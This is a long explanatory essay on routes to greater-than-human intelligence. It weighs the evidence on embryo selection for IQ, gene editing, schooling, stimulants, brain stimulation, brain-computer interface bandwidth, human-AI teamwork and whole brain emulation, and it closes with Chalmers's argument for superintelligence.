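In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer one or more of the embryos to the womb. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score. If the parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, the average benefit over a random choice is

expected gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × spread of the score among siblings

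The first part depends only on the number of embryos. The largest of five random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 will be about 1.16 on average. With ten draws, it will be about 1.54.

The expected gain from selecting an embryo also depends on how much the genetic score varies among the embryos. Siblings each receive a random half of each parent's genes, so the variance of the score among them is about half its variance in the population. If the score explains 10% of the population variance in IQ, the differences in score among siblings correspond to about 5%. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the standard deviation of the predicted IQs among siblings is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos should be about 1.54 standard deviations above their average, a gain of 1.54 × 3.4, or roughly 5 points.

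Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, made a much more optimistic projection. They simulated ten million couples and assumed a spread of 7.5 points among each couple's embryos. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten. A spread of 7.5 points implies a score that explains half the variation in IQ, so they were estimating the gain from a very good predictor, which no one had in 2014. The blog post expected a model with "tight accuracy" within five to ten years, but ten years later, Lin and Plomin's score explains 12% of the variation.

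Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used an existing genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. They paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random and simulated the embryos each pair could produce. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and choosing from five, the usual number from one round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

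The two papers use essentially the same arithmetic, and their results differ almost entirely because they assume different accuracies. The table applies the formula to a range of accuracies.

| Source of the accuracy figure | Variance in IQ explained | Gain from best of five | Gain from best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Worked example above | 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 |
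| Lin and Plomin, early adulthood | 12% | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Nucleus, adjusted claim | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, implied | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Selection on common variants would probably reach its limit before the last row. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis, estimates that common variants explain at least a third of the variation in intelligence scores, which would limit the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 9 points. Nucleus says that its score already captures 62% of the common genetic variance. If so, a perfect score based on common variants would add only about 2 points to the gain its score gives now.

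Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. The expected maximum rises from 1.54 with ten embryos to 2.51 with a hundred and 3.24 with a thousand, so having a hundred times as many embryos slightly more than doubles the gain. Karavani and colleagues, using an approximate formula, estimated a 1.7-fold increase. To gain 15 points with a score that explains 12% of the variance, a couple would need nearly 30,000 embryos. Visscher and colleagues likewise say that a change of one standard deviation would take tens of thousands.

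In practice, couples gain less than the formula predicts. The embryo with the best score may fail to implant, or the pregnancy may miscarry, and the parents then use the second or third best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of real IVF patients, using the best scoring method available in 2016. The expected gain fell from about 3 IQ points, for simply choosing the best of ten embryos, to between 0.4 and 0.7. Older mothers usually produce fewer embryos and would gain even less. Parents who also want to avoid several diseases have to accept a smaller IQ gain, since the embryo that scores best for one trait is seldom the best for another.

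Results also vary widely around the average. Karavani and colleagues considered a favourable case with ten embryos, average parents and a score that explains 15% of the variance. The chosen child's expected IQ is about 106, but it could easily fall anywhere from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below the population average. They also looked at 28 real families with about ten grown children each. Height scores are much more accurate than IQ scores, yet the child with the highest height score was the tallest in only a quarter of those families.

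A small gain in average IQ can greatly increase the number of exceptionally able people. If a group's average rises by 5 points and its spread stays the same, nearly three times as many of its members will exceed 145. This is probably the fairest argument for taking embryo selection seriously as a source of scientists. Selection would produce more people as clever as the cleverest now alive, but no one cleverer.

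### What companies sell, and who objects

By 2026 several companies were selling embryo selection by polygenic score. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* names Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Orchid and Genomic Prediction mostly emphasise avoiding disease, but *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that Herasight also screens for height, longevity and IQ. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, a full cycle typically costs $50,000 to $200,000, and the clients are mostly technology executives and investors.

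Nucleus made the boldest claim in September 2026, when it launched a set of models called Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said that the intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The model does not change any DNA, and the 14 points are the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The white paper puts the gain over an average embryo, a more realistic comparison, at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. The formula gives the same results if the score explains 19% of the variance, so the dispute is about whether it does. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and concluded that even the best possible predictor of this type would gain only about 6 points from ten embryos, which is less than Nucleus claims.

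A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately pick out the smartest embryo. The company said it would appeal. The objection is compatible with a real average gain because, as the height data show, selecting by a score can raise the average even if the score usually fails to identify the best child in a family.

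The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening was unproven and that doctors should not use it clinically. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, points out that most of the data come from modelling rather than births. A study of breast cancer scores, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, found mostly modest differences between embryos and did not support using screening on its own in routine care.

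A fair, direct test of the IQ claims is more than a decade away. City News Service reported in March 2026 that the oldest children born after this kind of screening were just over five, and Lin and Plomin's score becomes a good predictor only in adulthood. The test would also need many more than the few hundred such children born so far.

Screening embryos for traits such as IQ is legal in the United States, according to Carmi Lab, but Visscher and colleagues note that many other jurisdictions permit genetic testing of embryos only to prevent a serious disease. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act has such a rule.

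### Iterated embryo selection

Embryo selection is weak mainly because parents can select only once per generation. Shulman and Bostrom thought that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years. They expected much larger changes if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, because a laboratory could then breed several generations of embryos without waiting for each one to grow up.

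In iterated embryo selection, technicians would choose the embryos with the best scores, extract stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm within about six months. They would combine these to make new embryos and repeat the process. Ten rounds would take about five years, and only embryos from the last round would become children.

The gains would add up, but not at a constant rate. Each round leaves less variation among the embryos, because more of them carry the same favourable variants. The score would also become less reliable, because each generation reshuffles the DNA, gradually separating the markers from the variants they stand for, and the embryos become less genetically similar to the people whose genomes researchers used to build the score. Breeding from a few embryos causes inbreeding, so the laboratory would have to start with many donors or use some of its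 selection to remove harmful variants. In either case, Shulman and Bostrom warn, the children would be less closely related to the parents who raise them, which might make the method unattractive.

The main technical obstacle, according to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Researchers have made progress mostly in mice and rats, and less with human cells. Conception, a start-up backed by Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs, but in March 2026 City News Service described such work as early-stage research. Iteration would also require every step to work safely many times in a row. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that the first use is more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million, but notes that stem-cell research has no steady trend from which to forecast.

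Eggs made from blood or skin cells would be useful even without repeated rounds of selection, because a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos. With 500 embryos and a score that explains 12% of the variance, the expected gain is about 11 IQ points. That would be a large effect for one family, but the children would still be well within the present human range.

### Editing many variants at once

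Editing could in principle give an embryo favourable variants that its parents did not pass on, including ones that neither parent has, and could change many variants in a single generation. Visscher and colleagues took the variants most strongly associated with each of several diseases, assumed that each variant was a cause, and calculated the effect of replacing up to ten of them.

Ten edits cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and the risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. Five edits lowered average LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, by about five standard deviations. Depression was much harder to change, and ten edits reduced the risk only from 15% to 9%.

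The model did not include intelligence, but each edit would probably change it less than the traits that showed the largest effects. Those effects came from rare, unusually strong protective variants that most people lack, while the known variants have only small effects on IQ. If one copy of a variant adds at most 0.15 points, raising IQ by 15 points requires at least 100 changes, all to the right variants. Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about thirty years, but they call the prospect highly uncertain.

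Editing also requires knowing which variants cause a trait. Selection can rank embryos by markers, which tend to be inherited along with the causal variants, but editing a marker alone does not change the trait. Researchers have linked tens of thousands of variants to human traits, in most cases without knowing which ones are causal. For a trait such as IQ, the loss is proportional, so if half of the edited variants are only markers, half of the expected gain disappears. The unnecessary edits may also have other effects.

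A single variant often affects several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Carmi Lab notes that genetic tendencies towards higher IQ go with higher risks of anorexia and autism. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that variants for intelligence generally go with *less* disease, so selecting on many traits at once would avoid most harmful combinations. Selection can only avoid side effects that researchers have measured, and Visscher and colleagues point out that very little is known about variants with different roles at different stages of development. Some large changes might prevent an embryo from surviving.

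Editing tools also sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place. Visscher and colleagues modelled these errors and found a substantial loss of fitness (survival and fertility) when the chance of an unintended edit was at least 20% and the typical harm from one was large. A small risk per edit would add up over hundreds of edits. But the tools are improving, and engineered versions can already make dozens of separate edits in a cell. Researchers might also need fewer edits than Visscher and colleagues assumed. Doctors have produced large changes in sickle cell patients by editing the DNA that controls one gene, although the common variant at that site has a much smaller effect.

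The only widely known attempt to create gene-edited babies was far simpler than editing for intelligence would be. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. British law bars clinics from implanting embryos with edited nuclear DNA. Since 2015, the US Congress has attached a clause to the Food and Drug Administration's budget that stops the agency from considering trials involving edited embryos.

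Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India favoured editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. They suggest that other governments might allow it too, for fear of being outcompeted.

### Beyond the range of living people

*SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his claim that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

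The argument for raising intelligence genetically starts from the finding that most genetic variation in traits such as height behaves as though each variant adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever other variants a person has. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect IQ equally and that the better version of each is as common as the worse one. Everyone has two copies of each, so an average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of a possible 20,000. The standard deviation is only about 71 copies. If the variants together explain a third of the variation in IQ, those 71 copies are worth about 8.7 points, or 0.12 points each. A person with all 20,000 favourable copies would have 141 standard deviations more of them than average, and an IQ more than 1,200 points above average.

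Nobody should take that last figure literally, and the argument does not depend on it. An extra 100 points would require only about 820 more favourable copies, 8% of those the average person lacks. On the usual bell curve, an IQ of 200 would occur about once in 77 billion people. Ordinary reproduction never produces such combinations because they are too improbable, like 20,000 coin tosses all coming up heads, but that improbability has no bearing on whether they would work.

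Applying the same reasoning to height shows why caution is needed. Visscher and colleagues describe a height score built from about 12,000 variants, with a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres. On the same simple assumptions, a person with every height-increasing variant would be almost eight metres tall. A human body of that size could not support itself, so the effects must stop adding up at some point, but the calculation does not show where.

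Geneticists have tested additivity only on combinations of variants that already exist. Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall basketball player whose genetic score for height was more than four standard deviations above average. Among the eight billion people alive, the most extreme score for any trait should be a little over six standard deviations from average. An extra 100 IQ points would take the score in the example to nearly twelve standard deviations. Two variants that are harmless separately might do damage together, and if the combination is rare enough, no study of living people would detect it. Limits on heat and skull size would also constrain any large increase in brain tissue.

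Visscher and colleagues also modelled stabilising selection, in which people near the average survive and reproduce best. When this selection was strong, a large change in a trait substantially reduced fitness. It is unclear whether intelligence is under strong selection of this kind. If the main drawback of greater intelligence was that a larger brain needed more food, modern people can easily eat enough, but if it was that the brain became less stable, the problem would remain.

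The evidence for additivity is good enough to make a gain of two or three standard deviations believable, if someone solves the laboratory problems, because people with such genomes already exist and are healthy. Visscher and colleagues discuss a safeguard that would allow only combinations of protective variants that already occur naturally. They estimate that about one person in two billion carries ten particular variants that protect against Alzheimer's disease, so even very rare combinations would qualify. If legislators applied a similar rule to intelligence, parents could aim for a child as able as the most gifted people alive, but no more able.

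## Changing living brains, linking them to machines and copying them

Unlike choosing or editing embryos, a method that worked on adults could help people already alive and would avoid the wait for children to grow up. People could try to improve the adult brain through teaching, drugs or electrical stimulation. They could also try to connect it to a computer or, in theory, copy it into one.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where the aim is to restore an ability that someone has lost. An implant that lets a paralysed person write at half the speed of a typist is a major medical success, but it would slow down a healthy person. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of drugs and other methods, reserves "enhancement" for improvements beyond what good health requires. Even someone enhanced in this sense may be no cleverer than many people already alive, whereas step 3 requires minds well above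 any of them.

### Schooling, drugs and electrical stimulation

School is the best-tested way of raising intelligence scores. Cleverer children tend to stay in education longer, so comparing graduates with people who left early can't show how much school itself raises scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, from three kinds of study that try to correct for this.

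Studies that adjust for people's scores on an earlier test estimate a gain of 1.2 IQ points per extra year of education. Studies of legal changes that kept children in school longer estimate 2.1 points. In Norway, for example, districts added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in the 1960s, and young men's scores on the army's entry test rose by about 3.7 points per added year. Studies that compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school estimate 5.2 points, but those children were about ten when tested, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

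Two more years of school, at 2.1 points each, would add about as much as choosing the best of five embryos with Lin and Plomin's score. But the people who gained from the new laws would otherwise have left school early. Nobody knows whether the gains keep adding up, and a scientist with twenty years of education might get nothing from another one. The evidence is weakest for higher education, because it comes from the studies that adjust for an earlier test. If that test was noisy, the adjustment misses some of the original difference in ability, which then looks like an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports a smaller benefit after correcting for this. Most of the studies also looked at separate skills, so it is unclear whether school raises general intelligence or only some of the abilities that tests measure.

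Drugs act faster but have smaller effects. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies of the immediate effects of modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and d-amphetamine on healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average and methylphenidate by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. Gains of that size would equal about 2 and 3 IQ points, though they may not carry over to an IQ test. Methylphenidate improved recall and sustained attention more, by a little over 0.4 standard deviations each. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites another analysis that found a much larger effect for methylphenidate, 1.4, but still concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

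Short laboratory tests are not much like research, which involves searching through a huge number of possible approaches. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a task that is a little closer to research. Forty people had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Choosing the items with the most value per unit of weight often fails, because the remaining weight allowance can be too small for any other item. Each person did the task on each of the three drugs and on a placebo, at least a week apart, without knowing which they had taken.

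The drugs made people try harder but search less effectively. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on the placebo. Methylphenidate and d-amphetamine also made them move items in and out of the knapsack six or seven more times per problem. Modafinil's effects on effort were small enough to be due to chance. On all three drugs, each move added less value. People found the best solution about as often as on the placebo, roughly half the time, and their knapsacks were worth slightly less on average.

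People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, while weaker performers improved. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made people less systematic, which hurts people with a good system most. The trial was small and tested single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to speed up science by giving stimulants to the ablest scientists.

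Electrical stimulation has a similar record. In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through the brain, which may make neurons easier to excite and help people learn from practice. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials in which healthy adults trained with either real or sham stimulation. Real stimulation added 0.19 standard deviations to their performance on tests of working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. The benefit was clear on practised tasks. On other tasks it was smaller and might have been zero, although the trials had too little data to show that the benefit really differed between the two kinds of task. A gain limited to practised tasks would be of little use to researchers, who have to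 solve unfamiliar problems.

### How an implant reads the brain

If the brain is hard to improve, a better connection to computers might help. An implanted brain-computer interface typically uses an array of about a hundred tiny electrodes in the part of the cortex that plans and controls movement. When a neuron fires, nearby electrodes pick up a brief change in voltage, called a spike. Software counts these spikes many times a second, producing a list of numbers that changes as the person tries to move.

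To train the software, researchers ask a paralysed person to try to write or say chosen sentences, while a program learns which patterns of spikes go with which pen strokes or speech sounds. The program can then estimate the most likely letters or sounds in a new sentence, and a language model uses the surrounding words to correct mistakes. The person still has to try to write or speak, because the program decodes the movement commands that the brain would normally send to the hand or mouth, not some faster language of thought.

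*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites a handwriting implant from 2021 that reached 90 characters a minute and a speech implant from 2023 that reached 62 words a minute. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger and colleagues, 2023) reported 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024), a man with motor neurone disease used an implant to communicate at roughly 32 words a minute with 97.5% accuracy. These are large improvements for people who have lost their speech, but they are still slower than an expert typist, who manages 120 words a minute, or a comfortable spoken presentation, at about 160.

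Devices that let people control a computer without surgery can be much slower than a mouse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointed at targets using a device that senses signals through the forehead. They achieved 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with about 5 or 6 with a mouse. This measure combines speed and accuracy, and a bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

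Researchers have tested speech implants on people with severe paralysis, for whom the possible benefit justifies brain surgery. The trials therefore provide little evidence about what a healthy person could gain. An implant would benefit a healthy person only if it worked better than both speaking and typing.

Vinge guessed in 1993 that a link of just 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. Much slower links have turned out to be useful. At Zheng and Meister's rate of one bit per character of English, the 62-word-per-minute speech implant carries about 5 bits per second. Vinge was probably thinking of raw bits, which would give a rate several times higher for the same text because English is so predictable. He also guessed that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but warned that it would need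 an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes and a detailed understanding of how vision works.

Getting useful information into the optic nerve has been very difficult, though not for lack of capacity. Zheng and Meister estimate that the nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second, a hundred times Vinge's guess. Companies spent decades developing implants that stimulate the retina of blind patients, but Zheng and Meister report that all the patients remain legally blind. Vinge thought adding a new high-bandwidth channel to an adult brain would be even harder, and suggested letting animal embryos develop with the electrodes already in place.

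### Ten bits per second

Even a perfect implant might not let people communicate much faster. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. To measure this, they count the different actions a person could have taken and ignore variations that make no difference to the result, such as how hard a typist hits a key. The typist's 120 words a minute is two words a second, so

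2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A keyboard has far more than two keys, but the next letter of an English sentence is usually easy to guess. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

Zheng and Meister tested whether slow fingers explain the result by looking at people who study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so taking one in requires about 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in just under 12 bits per second, and spent only slightly longer turning it. If slow fingers were the bottleneck, studying the cube should have taken a much smaller share of the time.

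| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Implant decoding handwriting, 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Implant decoding speech, 62 words a minute | 5 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, measured across 17 languages | 39 |

Ten bits per second is clearly a rough figure, and some of Zheng and Meister's own examples are several times higher. Their argument still holds, because they are trying to explain a gap of a hundred million to one between what the senses take in and what people do with it. The imprecision matters to someone designing an implant, though, because an implant that carried 10 bits per second would match a typist, while one that carried 40 would be four times as fast.

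Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" and that fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". People feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can say, perhaps because they could think about any of a thousand things in the next second, not because they are thinking about all of them. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

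Neuroscientists disagree about how broadly the estimate applies. Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass". Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes, such as those that control walking, might carry far more information, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, which makes implants, objects that researchers often use very simple decisions, such as whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, while the brain is also processing the rest of the scene. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, and its objection doesn't really fit the card and cube examples. But its founder, Matt Angle, accepts much of the case, and in *The Speed of Human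 Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he puts the limit at under 50 bits per second across many tasks.

The best objection is that all the estimates come from people who used their eyes, hands and voices, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that this is an open question but gives reasons to doubt that such a stream would be thousands of times faster. Brains evolved to control bodies, and some of their rhythms are almost the same in mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand. This may be because muscles work at similar speeds in all these animals, so planning movements much faster would have been no use.

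Jiang also points out that recording more neurons does not necessarily yield more messages. A sensitive implant might pick up words that a person was reading, considering or trying not to say, and the person would still have to choose which ones to send. Software could save time by predicting the rest of a sentence, as phones do now, but the person would need time to check its guesses. An implant also could not simply install a skill. A pianist's ability depends on the size and strength of her hands and on years of correcting her own mistakes, so a copy of the activity in her cortex would not fit someone else's body. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

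But bits per second do not measure intelligence. A beginner and a world champion each need about 5 bits to specify one of 30 legal chess moves, but the champion chooses better moves. A scientist might work for a year on a 6,000-word paper that takes 50 minutes to type at 120 words a minute, so a link that doubled the typing speed would save only 25 minutes. To raise intelligence, an implant would have to improve thinking, perhaps by enlarging working memory or doing some of the reasoning, and no existing implant does anything like this.

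### Working with AI

People can already hand some of their reasoning to a computer without surgery. Vinge counted such partnerships as intelligence amplification, and he suggested entering teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, since programs could already beat almost all humans. Such teams did well for a while, and in 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that was open to grandmasters with their own computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can rarely improve on their moves.

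Chess may be unusual, but experiments in other fields had already shown that adding a person to an AI system does not always help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, and there were signs of gains in creating text or images. Working together usually helped when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, presumably because the person overruled it at the wrong times.

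Those experiments used AI systems that are now several generations old, so the averages are weak evidence about current tools. But the last pattern implies that as AI improves, people should add something in fewer tasks, unless they get better at knowing when to trust it. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave nearly 1,300 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong. Language models from 2024 named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenario directly. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, which was no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Those consulting the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. A doctor would probably have asked better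 questions than these members of the public did.

Relying on AI may also weaken the person's own skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed to the drop.

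*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, against 67% for those who could not. But some of those who asked the assistant for explanations learned well, so the loss depends on how people use the assistant. The experiment was also too short to show what happens over a career.

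Forgetting a skill does not matter much if the tool that replaces it is always available, and few people regret losing the ability to do long division quickly. Losing skills matters more in intelligence amplification, where a person is supposed to guide the machine and notice its mistakes. If the machine does more of the thinking each year, Vinge's easier route to superhuman intelligence gradually becomes ordinary AI.

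### Copying a brain

Part of the neuroscientists' puzzle about slow thought is why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. Drugs and implants seem unlikely to let one brain do this, but a thousand copies of the same mind could do it easily.

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. Someone would first have to scan the brain, which at present means preserving it with chemicals after death, cutting it into slices at least a few hundred times thinner than a sheet of paper, and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. The images have to be sharp enough to show synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another.

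Software then reconstructs the wiring by following each neuron from slice to slice. It makes mistakes, so people have to check the results. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) maps the complete wiring of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Checking the map took about 33 person-years of work.

A wiring diagram doesn't show what the neurons do, so the next stage is to write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for the fly with a very simple model. They treated all neurons as the same kind of switch, estimated the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and predicted from the images whether it excites or inhibits. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons,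 the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding in real flies.

That is impressive for such a crude model, but it is far from a copy of a fly. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and it leaves out hunger and other internal states. Its connections never change, so it can't learn or remember, and it could not reproduce what a particular fly had learned. The purpose of a human emulation would be to reproduce an individual's memories and skills.

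The last stage is to run the model on a computer, connected to a real or simulated body and surroundings. If Jiang is right that much of the complexity of behaviour lies in the body and its surroundings, a poor simulation of them might give poor results even with a perfect copy of the brain. Nobody knows how much computing power the model would need. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which some participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, he wrote, the computers of the time might have been up to ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Others at the workshop put the gap at three.

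Mammal brains are much harder to map than fly brains. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The team had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in this sample while the living mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare each recorded neuron's wiring with its activity, as the modelling stage requires. A human brain is more than a million times larger than the sample, and people have checked only a small part of the sample's wiring by hand.

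Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm wiring diagram to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, so the cost would have to fall roughly another thousandfold before anyone might pay for it. A wiring diagram is also not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the worm's in 1986, but they still have no emulation that reproduces everything the living animal does, even though it has only 302 neurons, because they don't know enough about how each neuron behaves.

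Storage, by contrast, looks manageable. Zheng and Meister calculate that recording the strength of every synapse in a human brain would take about 50 terabytes. They also argue that a person learning as fast as memory champions for a hundred years would take in at most about 4 gigabytes. Copying still wouldn't be easy, because nobody knows which features of the synapses hold those few gigabytes, so a scanner would have to capture them all.

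If emulation worked, it would remove several limits on living brains. On faster computers, an emulation could run a thousand times faster than a brain and experience a year in under nine hours, although any physical experiments it needed would take as long as before. A company could train one emulated researcher and make a thousand copies, each starting with all her knowledge and blind spots. Engineers could also keep backups, undo changes that went wrong, and add simulated neurons without being constrained by heat or skull size.

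None of this makes the copied mind cleverer. An emulation of an average physicist would be an average physicist, however fast it ran, and Vinge's doubts about a fast dog apply here too. Emulation appeals to many people because it might work if engineers copied the brain's parts accurately, even if nobody understood intelligence. Improving the copy is a different problem, which is why Chalmers asked whether a method of making minds can be extended to make better ones. Without a theory of intelligence, researchers could still change a few connections in many copies, test the results and keep whatever helped. This would resemble natural selection with a generation time of hours, but most random changes to a working brain do harm, and the researchers would be making them to something that might be a person.

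## Whether smarter designers make still smarter ones

Step 4 of the argument is that better minds are better at improving minds. Good treated this as part of what "ultraintelligent" means. Chalmers argued for it, and later philosophers have mostly attacked or defended the version in his 2010 paper.

He used three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, a much higher bar than in everyday use. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

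1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build human-level AI in the next decade.

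Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow. If a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which could be said of almost anything.

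He gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the emulation would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He later treated the evolutionary argument as secondary, because intelligent life may have needed a lot of luck to evolve. In both arguments, he judged intelligence only by behaviour. A machine that did everything a brilliant scientist does would count as intelligent even if it didn't understand or feel anything, and it would have the same effects on the world.

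### Methods that people can extend

The extension premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers who had built an AI by machine learning could probably soon find a better learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Ordinary reproduction also makes human-level minds, but it is not extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers thought emulation would still help researchers find an extendible method.

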